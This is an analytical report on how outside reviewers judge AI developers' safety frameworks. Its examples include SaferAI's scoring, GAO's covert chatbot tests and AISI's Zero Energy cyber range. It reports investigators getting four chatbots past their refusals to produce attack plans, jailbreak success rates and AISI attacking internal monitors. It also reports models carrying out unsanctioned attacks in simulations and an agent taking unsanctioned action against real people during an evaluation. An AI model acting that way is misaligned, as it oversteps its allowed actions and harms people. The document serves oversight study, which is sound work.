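# Reviewing AI developers' safety thresholds without enforcement power

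## What safety thresholds are and what a review without power can do

A safety framework is an AI developer's written policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, each publish one. The developer writes the framework, sets the threshold at which an ability counts as too dangerous, and can revise both. Government institutes and independent organisations have begun to check these judgements, usually without legal power to demand information, change a threshold or stop a release. Their reviews are advisory, so the developer may lawfully ignore the findings.

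### What a framework contains

Most frameworks deal with a short list of severe harms. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously in advanced ways. For each danger, the developer describes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it promises stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, restricting access and protecting it from theft. To find out how close a model is to a threshold, developers run evaluations, which test what it can do or how it behaves.

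Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is fairly typical. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, 2026, applies the threshold to AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate science degree) to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, where the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". For models at that level, Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users only, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and a set of security controls. The policy also recommends that all developers in the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing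 their models. The threshold and the recommendation both depend heavily on the word "significantly", but neither quantifies it.

OpenAI uses two levels. According to Bengio and colleagues, a model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones, and at Critical the company commits to halting further development until its safeguards and security meet a specified standard. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, Astra, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems. It needs suitable tools and access, but not human direction at every stage.

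### Where frameworks came from

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with first proposing what METR called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic adopted one in September 2023 and describes its principle as "if-then": if a model exceeds certain capability levels, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on December 18, 2023, and Google DeepMind dates the first version of its own framework to May 17, 2024. That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, 16 developers signed voluntary commitments to publish frameworks for their most capable models.

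At least 12 companies had a frontier AI safety policy by November 2025, and the number had more than doubled within the year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

These documents change often. Anthropic's went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The biggest change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had committed to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates the measures it plans to take regardless from the more ambitious ones it recommends to the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It argues that if a careful developer paused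 while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This changes a reviewer's job, because Anthropic no longer breaks its own policy if it falls short of the industry recommendations.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 after Astra came near the Critical threshold. When a developer revises its rules as a model approaches a threshold, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the developer has learned something about the danger or is relaxing its standards to accommodate the model.

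### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model, while a risk threshold is the highest likelihood and severity of harm that a developer or regulator will accept. Risk depends on more than a model's abilities, so two equally capable models can carry very different risks if one has strong safeguards and anyone can download and modify the other.

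Bengio and colleagues found that frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Some frameworks, such as Magic's and xAI's, do define thresholds numerically, but they use scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. These scores measure a model's ability, so a developer can state exactly which score triggers action without saying how much harm it is prepared to accept.

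In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides how much risk is acceptable, and operators must prove that their plants comply. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, the risk of core damage must stay below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and the risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. The British regulator relies much less on numbers and asks operators to show, case by case, that they have reduced risk as far as is economically and technically feasible. In both countries, a public authority judges the operator's proof and controls its licence. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established mechanism for validating, before release, an AI developer's decision about how much risk to accept.

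The missing numbers are understandable. A reactor's failure rate depends largely on the reactor and its operators, but the danger from a model that knows a lot of virology also depends on how many people want to do harm with it, how competent they already are and what else stands in their way. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine that a model has passed a threshold. Even so, anyone who sets a capability threshold to limit risk has made assumptions about attackers, whether or not they wrote them down.

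### An illustrative calculation

The following figures are invented to show how much those assumptions matter. Suppose that ten groups attempt a biological attack each year and that each has a 0.1% chance of success. The yearly risk of a successful attack is then about 10 × 0.1% = 1%. If society accepts 0.1 percentage points of added yearly risk from a new model, the total can rise to 1.1%. Each group's chance of success can therefore rise from 0.1% to 0.11%, a relative increase of 10%.

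Now let there be fifty groups. The starting risk is 5% and the ceiling is 5.1%, so each group's chance may rise only to 0.102%, a relative rise of 2%. In general:

permitted relative rise = accepted added risk ÷ (number of groups × each group's starting chance)

The same model, improving every group's chances by 5%, is therefore acceptable if there are ten groups but not if there are fifty. Each group's starting chance matters just as much. If ten groups start at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the model uses up the allowance only when it doubles their chances.

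The formula also assumes that the number of groups stays fixed. If there are ten groups at 0.1% each, a model that leads an eleventh to try, with the same chance as the rest, uses up the whole allowance without making anyone more skilled. The result also depends on what counts as "added" risk. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If ten releases in a row each add 0.1 percentage points to the level left by the previous one, the yearly risk rises by a full percentage point even though every release was within its limit.

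Nobody could measure the permitted rise directly, either. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 0.11% success rate from a 0.1% one would take about 1.6 million attempts with the model and as many without it. Developers therefore have to test proxies, such as the quality of a written plan, and infer the risk from the results. A reviewer who is told only that a model is "below the threshold" cannot check that inference. The reviewer needs to know how many attackers the developer assumed, how capable it assumed they were, what it compared the model with, and how much added harm it would accept.

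### Four questions for a reviewer

Reviewers can assess whether a safety threshold is set in the right place, whether a model has crossed it, whether the safeguards suffice, and whether the company followed its own policy. Testing the model helps a good deal in judging whether it has crossed the threshold and somewhat in judging the safeguards, but even thorough testing is close to useless for judging where the threshold should be or whether the company followed its policy.

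An evaluation can show how a model performs against a threshold, but where the threshold belongs depends on who the likely attackers are and what holds them back, as in the calculation above. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May to "better track the threat model of concern". The placement also depends on how much risk people should have to tolerate, which is not a technical question.

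Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold is fairly straightforward for some thresholds, but it is harder when the developer has not said in advance which result would count. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one. Anthropic reached the same verdict for the next version, Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model, yet no expert team's report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the verdict but objected that it was unclear what higher number would have changed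 it. That seems a fair complaint, because an outside tester could reproduce every score and still have no triggering result to compare it with.

Other thresholds cover more than a single model. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in pace, or if it expects this to happen, for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.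 The day before, Anthropic had published its assessment that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, but a tester with unlimited use of Mythos 5.2 and no access to the company's forecasts could not have confirmed or refuted the announcement.

Testers can at least attack a model's safeguards and report what gets through. Bengio and colleagues cite developers' own figures, for models released up to July 2025, in which attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time at prompt injection (feeding a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards). A successful attack is strong evidence that a safeguard is weak. Testers with little access or few resources frequently miss flaws, so a failed attack is weaker evidence that the safeguard is sound. Some safeguards are outside the model, and testers can't assess those by querying it. For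 example, whether a thief or a disloyal employee could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, depends on the company's computers and staff.

Checking whether a company followed its own policy mostly means checking records. In October 2024 Anthropic published a short list of its own lapses. It had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and in one domain the tests were not explicitly designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. The company judged that each lapse posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work. The lapses were small, but testing the model could not have revealed the missed deadline, and the company itself judged how much it mattered. An audit, meaning an independent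 check of a company's claims and conduct against stated criteria, could address both problems. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of compliance with frameworks, and they cite a study in which companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

### What powers a reviewer may have

How far a reviewer gets with any of these questions depends on what the developer must do in response. The table lists the powers a reviewer could have, roughly from weakest to strongest.

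| Power | What the reviewer can do | What the developer may lawfully do |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Request documents, results and explanations | Decline, or answer in part |
| Testing | Run evaluations on a model that the developer provides | Withhold the model or limit access |
| Publishing | Tell customers, legislators and the public what it found | Dispute the findings, or carry on as before |
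| Recommending | Propose a different threshold, better safeguards or a delay | Ignore the proposal |
| Compelling | Demand information under the law | Comply, or challenge the demand |
| Ordering changes | Require different safeguards or procedures | Comply, or appeal |
| Fining | Impose a financial penalty | Pay, or appeal |
| Blocking | Forbid or suspend a release | Hold the model back, or appeal |

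Advisory review stops at recommending. Everything below that row needs enforcement power, which only law can give. An advisory reviewer may not have even the four powers above the line in full. A confidentiality agreement can restrict what it publishes, and some reviewers cannot ask or test and only score published frameworks. Of the four powers, publishing is the most likely to affect an unwilling developer, since customers, investors and legislators can act on a finding that the company ignores, though the effect depends on whether they do.

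Behrens and Özcan found that the stronger powers are ordinary in other dangerous industries. They found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and inspect for compliance, and that nuclear regulators can withdraw an operator's licence. Anthropic itself writes that the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

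A regulator may, however, have enforcement power over some of the four questions but not others. For example, a law can let the regulator fine a developer for breaking its own framework while leaving the developer free to set its own thresholds.

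## Reviews made without the developer's cooperation

A reviewer who gets no help from a developer can still read its published framework to see what the company has promised. They can also open an ordinary account with its chatbot to check whether a safeguard holds, at least on the day of the test.

### Scoring the documents

Before hosting the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and on October 27 it issued guidance on what such policies might cover. The companies had no legal duty to respond, but several did. Their policies were the first large batch of documents available to outside reviewers, who scored them.

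Other scorecards followed, including AI Lab Watch, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and a set of ratings that the nonprofit SaferAI published in October 2024. SaferAI's researchers then carried out a much more detailed review. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria, with quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. The criteria come from an earlier paper by Campos and colleagues that adapts risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

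Each score is 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Zero means the framework never mentions the practice, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. A firm "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Within each area, the researchers weighted the criteria by their judgement of importance. One researcher drafted the scores for the first three areas and another drafted those for governance, then two more checked every score for consistency.

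The researchers read only the frameworks. They left out research papers and the reports that companies publish with each model, because those may describe a one-off exercise instead of a lasting commitment. A company without a framework gets no score. Six of the companies that promised a framework at the 2024 Seoul summit, including Mistral AI, had not published one.

### From a sentence to a score

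One criterion concerns risk tolerance, the study's name for a risk threshold. The test is whether the company has at least described in words the most risk it will accept for each kind of risk it covers. A scenario, a number of deaths or a sum of economic damage is enough.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines its capability thresholds as levels at which a model without mitigations may pose "heightened risk of severe harm". Stelling and colleagues gave this definition a score of 10% because the framework doesn't define "heightened" or "severe". The framework also sets no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend and becomes hard to control. Meta scored 75% on the same criterion because it described the outcomes it wanted to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale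 fraud.

The low score for Google DeepMind seems fair, because its framework is close to circular on this point. The risk from a model that has crossed a misuse threshold counts as acceptable if mitigations have reduced it to an "appropriate" level, and one consideration in judging whether the level is appropriate is whether it is "acceptable".

The 10% then passes through several layers of averaging:

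- Two other criteria, which carry the same weight, ask for probabilities and for a fully numerical tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 0% on both, so its average for defining a tolerance is about 3.3%.
- That average counts for 80% of the risk tolerance score. The other 20% is for the process of choosing a tolerance, where the company scored 5%. The result is 0.8 × 3.3% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 4%.
- Risk tolerance makes up 35% of the risk analysis area, and putting the tolerance into practice, where the company scored 30%, makes up the rest. The area score is therefore about 21%.
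- The average of 21% and the company's scores in the other areas (22%, 27% and 12%) is about 20%, its overall score.

Full marks on the original criterion would have raised the company's overall score by only about two percentage points. A large flaw in one part of a framework can therefore have little effect on the total, so the individual scores are more useful than the ranking.

All twelve developers scored below 25% on defining risk tolerances. Meta scored highest, at 22%, and nine scored below 10%. The scores are low partly because of the weights. A company that stated its tolerance perfectly in words, but gave no numbers and didn't explain how it chose the level, would score only about 27%. Still, it is reasonable to ask for numbers. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not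 say what probability of such harm it would accept. Without that probability, a reviewer cannot work out whether OpenAI's thresholds are low enough.

### What the scores show

Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best practice any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion.

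| Area | Highest score | Median | All best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |

Companies could greatly improve their governance by copying each other. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long known how to run risk committees and audits, while good methods don't yet exist for some of the analysis that AI needs. Their explanation fits the numbers, but it is also much easier for a company to write that it has a risk committee than to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

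Some of the companies' lowest scores were on outside review. All twelve scored 0% on promising to let external evaluators write up their findings without interference, and none scored above 25% on letting third parties vet its methods for testing capabilities. Anthropic committed to an outside compliance review about once a year, but the review would cover only procedure, not whether the safeguards worked.

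There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact figures. Three of the study's authors also co-wrote the paper that the criteria come from, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which finished third with 24%. The study discloses this, but a framework written with SaferAI's help may well fit SaferAI's criteria better than others do. Rankings also depend on what the scorer counts. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

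A bigger problem is that the scores measure what developers promise rather than what they do. In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual public report on its tests, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. The next version of that framework, published in August, still earned 75% for reporting risks to the public. Conversely, a company with strong internal practices but a vague framework will score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can score well for defining its thresholds while setting them too high to catch a dangerous model. A reviewer can tell from a framework alone that a threshold is vague or unexplained, but needs evidence about attackers and models to show that it is misplaced.

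### Commitments that weakened

Documents are better evidence of change because anyone can compare two versions. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study, and Stelling and colleagues found weaker wording in each. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders attack its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, but later said only that it "may" do so.

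Google DeepMind made several such changes between version 2.0 (February 2025) and version 3.0 (September 2025). In version 2.0, the threshold for automated AI research gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". It also replaces the names of three safety councils with "appropriate governance function". According to the study, version 3.0 also added a provision that lets the company justify a release by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models.

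Stelling and colleagues quote the phrase "marginal risk increases relative to competitors to justify deployment decisions" from page 7 of Google DeepMind's framework, but that page does not contain it. The page lists several considerations for judging whether mitigations are good enough, including what other public models can do and how well protected they are. It states that if those models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low". The study is right that the framework takes competitors' safeguards into account, but it overstates their weight, because a competitor's weak safeguards count in favour of a release without being enough to justify it.

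It is less clear whether Google DeepMind gave a reason for the new provision. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who announced version 3.0 for the company, described it as expanding the risks covered and refining the assessment process. In the framework's overview, the company argues that some mitigations protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. That argument could support the new provision, but the company does not use it that way. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own and published long explanations that readers can dispute.

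Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, keeps the comparison with other models almost word for word but is stricter in other respects. Version 3.0 said that the risk from a model past a misuse threshold would be acceptable "if, for example," certain conditions held. Version 3.1 drops "for example", which turns the examples into requirements. It also adds a lower tier of thresholds for risks that are significant but not yet severe, and one of these brings misalignment under an acceptance rule for the first time. According to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders.

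Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, which are meant to flag that a model may reach a capability threshold before the next assessment. Under version 3.0, if a model set off an alert but was still far from the capability threshold, the company might add further assessments. Under version 3.1, it may instead move the alert threshold if it judges the risk acceptable. An outside reader cannot tell whether the company made this change because the alerts were too sensitive, which would be sensible, or because it simply wanted fewer of them, which would be worrying.

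It is also hard to know whether public scoring led to any of the improvements. Version 3.1 came out four months after the study and dealt with two of its criticisms, the lack of any acceptance rule for misalignment and the missing detail on governance. But by then California and the European Union had passed laws that refer to developers' frameworks, so the company had other reasons to act. Stelling and colleagues write that research suggests companies often respond to public evaluation, but none of the four works they cite is about AI developers. Three are about corporate reputation in general, and the fourth, presumably cited by mistake, is about contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian students.

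The scores themselves are ageing as well. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the promise to pause.

### A covert test of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the products rather than reviewing the developers' documents. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it how people might misuse commercial AI tools. According to MeriTalk (2026), a government technology news site, GAO used survey and web traffic data to choose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and tested them in spring 2026. It dated its report October 16 and released it publicly on November 18.

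Investigators tested four AI platforms without the developers' knowledge, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). They used two scenarios: a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once.

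All four platforms put up some resistance, such as refusing requests, but within 12 hours of testing each had supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack. GAO checked the resulting plans through research, site visits and consultations with experts, and judged them largely viable, though they contained mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps and a proposed date that did not match any scheduled event. The report does not identify which platform gave which answers, and it withholds the prompts.

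Anthropic objected that the tests captured a single point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between platforms. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, so a second team of investigators might succeed nearly every time or fail nine times in ten.

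GAO found a failure on every platform, which is enough to show that the safeguards could fail, even without a success rate. The small sample is a strong reason not to rank the companies, but it does little to weaken the general finding.

OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' additions, and GAO did draw on outside sources and its own experience in assembling the plans. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI also reviewed 325 responses from the test, and FedScoop reported that it found three that fell short of its policies. If so, less than 1% of the answers broke OpenAI's rules, yet GAO still believed it had obtained what it was after. OpenAI and GAO were applying different standards of failure, and further trials would not settle which standard is right.

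All four companies said they had improved their products since the spring. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026), pointed out that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT. OpenAI put the same requests to its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported more refusals and safer answers. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran and judged the test itself, and a model that refuses known requests may still fail on new ones.

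Testing from outside the companies also limited what GAO could learn about safeguards that operate after a conversation. One company suspended an investigator's account after testing ended, and two others removed parts of the chat histories. IBTimes UK reports that the auditors could not determine whether the removals were safety measures or errors. The companies' internal records could probably have shown which they were.

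The test is even less useful for deciding where a capability threshold belongs. A threshold usually depends on how much a model adds to what people could do without it, and GAO had no comparison group working without AI. Anthropic pointed this out, and GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation. The test therefore doesn't show whether the investigators could have produced the plans with a search engine in a few more hours or could not have produced them at all without AI.

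The scenarios do not match the usual thresholds either. Most frameworks do not cover conventional bombs or physical attacks on the grid, so a company could fail GAO's test without breaking its own framework. It may have good reasons for leaving such attacks out, such as a lower death toll than a pandemic's, but few companies give their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on justifying the risks they exclude.

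GAO made no recommendations because it normally addresses them to government agencies, and here it was examining private products. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, plans an early hearing on AI safety. FedScoop reports that she may also seek to require more rigorous testing. Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail it could share, so that the company could reproduce the results and use them to strengthen its safeguards, according to a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

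## The UK AI Security Institute's testing by agreement

The Government Accountability Office could test only what any customer could buy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power over developers either, but they let it test models before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off.

### How the institute gets its models

AISI is a research organisation within the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* described the change as a shift towards cybersecurity. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Developers give AISI access to models before release under voluntary agreements,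 as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported. AISI is not a regulator and cannot order a developer to hand over a model.

AISI has built up these arrangements company by company. By February 2024, it had begun testing models before their release, and later that year it examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with its US counterpart. It announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and, in May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft covering dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The government also made a broader agreement with Anthropic in February 2025 that includes advice on using AI in public services. Ministers therefore want help from some of the companies that their own institute tests, so it matters whether AISI publishes results those companies would dislike.

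AISI publishes some of its findings. On September 28, 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services the target relies on.) OpenAI still gave AISI its next Astra model before releasing it in November.

Cooperation also gives AISI access that customers don't have. It has tested an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.5 and attacked the monitors that AI companies run internally. AISI doesn't need the developer's permission to test models whose weights anyone can download. In one comparison, it found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

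This kind of testing can cause harm. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The model responsible was Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI later published an analysis of the model's behaviour and described how it had tightened its own security, acknowledging that work remained. A developer could cite such an incident as a reason to withhold its next model from AISI.

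### The Zero Energy test

OpenAI gave AISI a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, with its cyber safeguards disabled. AISI tested it from November 10 to 13, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, and OpenAI released the model in mid-November. AISI published its findings on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which also covers the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

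Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network where testers can try out attacks. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a US security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the simulated network as belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate groups of Windows systems for its corporate, management and research networks. The protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that detects attacks. The designers did not deliberately include a route to the target, and Diario TI reports that the NCSC's review did not find a complete one.

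Each model started on a machine that was connected to the network, but it had no login details for the network. Its goal was to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research network. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows systems an attacker can often use it in place of the password. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this objective.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
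|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve attempts rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a success rate below about 78% under the same conditions. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut one further run short, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

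In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. GPT-5.6 Sol dates from July, so OpenAI's models went from failing every time on the harder range to succeeding every time within a few months.

### How much the conditions matter

A setup error made the test easier than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI calls this starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The test is therefore weak evidence of whether the models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

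The error probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. It is also the kind of mistake real companies make. AISI missed it in its own review of a network designed to be secure, and many ordinary networks probably contain similar errors.

The absence of active defenders is a more serious limitation. Automated protection was running, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders or responding to them. A competent team would have plenty of time to notice a 15-hour attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, another outside tester, gives some reason to think that this matters. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 85% to 100% at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% on tasks that involved evading detection, the skill that Zero Energy left out.

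AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because they did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked the latest security updates, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, since better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve performance.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He also said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

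The findings reached the Prime Minister before publication, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The NCSC then advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, take unnecessary systems off the internet and fix vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours. Haigh expected openly downloadable models to reach a similar level in 2027. If he is right, the advice will be useful whatever OpenAI does with its safeguards.

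### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Before Astra's release, OpenAI explained that a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find and develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, without human intervention. Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

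Zero Energy provides good evidence on the second route. The models had one objective and no human help, and AISI observed them forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building their own tools. The main doubt is whether the target was hardened enough. Irregular had concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", yet the same model solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Both findings can be right, given the range's faulty router and missing Windows protections, but a model's rating may depend on how strictly the developer interprets "hardened". The range provides much less evidence on the first route, which concerns many real critical systems.

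OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September, so AISI's result supported a decision the company had made on its own. OpenAI promises to halt development at this level until its protections are adequate, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra AI* reported that the rating also required additional safeguards before release.

OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to resist attempts to get prohibited help with cyberattacks. On the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but it still leaves room for a persistent attacker. OpenAI also made the model more cautious with accounts it considers higher risk and monitored those users more extensively. After AISI published its findings, OpenAI replied that the released version of Astra had tighter safeguards than the one AISI tested, and that users needed additional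 vetting for broader access.

AISI could not have required any of these measures, made OpenAI submit the model, delayed the release until the findings were public, or demanded proof that the safeguards met OpenAI's standard. If OpenAI had rated the model High instead of Critical, AISI could have published the same result, but OpenAI could have kept the lower rating. AISI also ran Zero Energy with the safeguards off, so its result cannot show whether they are good enough.

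### Whether findings change safeguards

AISI tests safeguards separately, by trying to break them and telling developers which attacks worked. In September 2025 it published an account of its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve their models' security. Three months later, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* credited AISI with working with companies to strengthen their safeguards. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described this as finding vulnerabilities with developers and fixing them before models are widely used.

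DSIT offered one measurement in support. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. This result, which comes from government testers rather than a developer, is good evidence that the safeguards improved. It is weaker evidence that AISI's findings caused the improvement, since developers also strengthen safeguards for their own reasons. DSIT is also AISI's parent department and has an interest in presenting AISI's work as effective.

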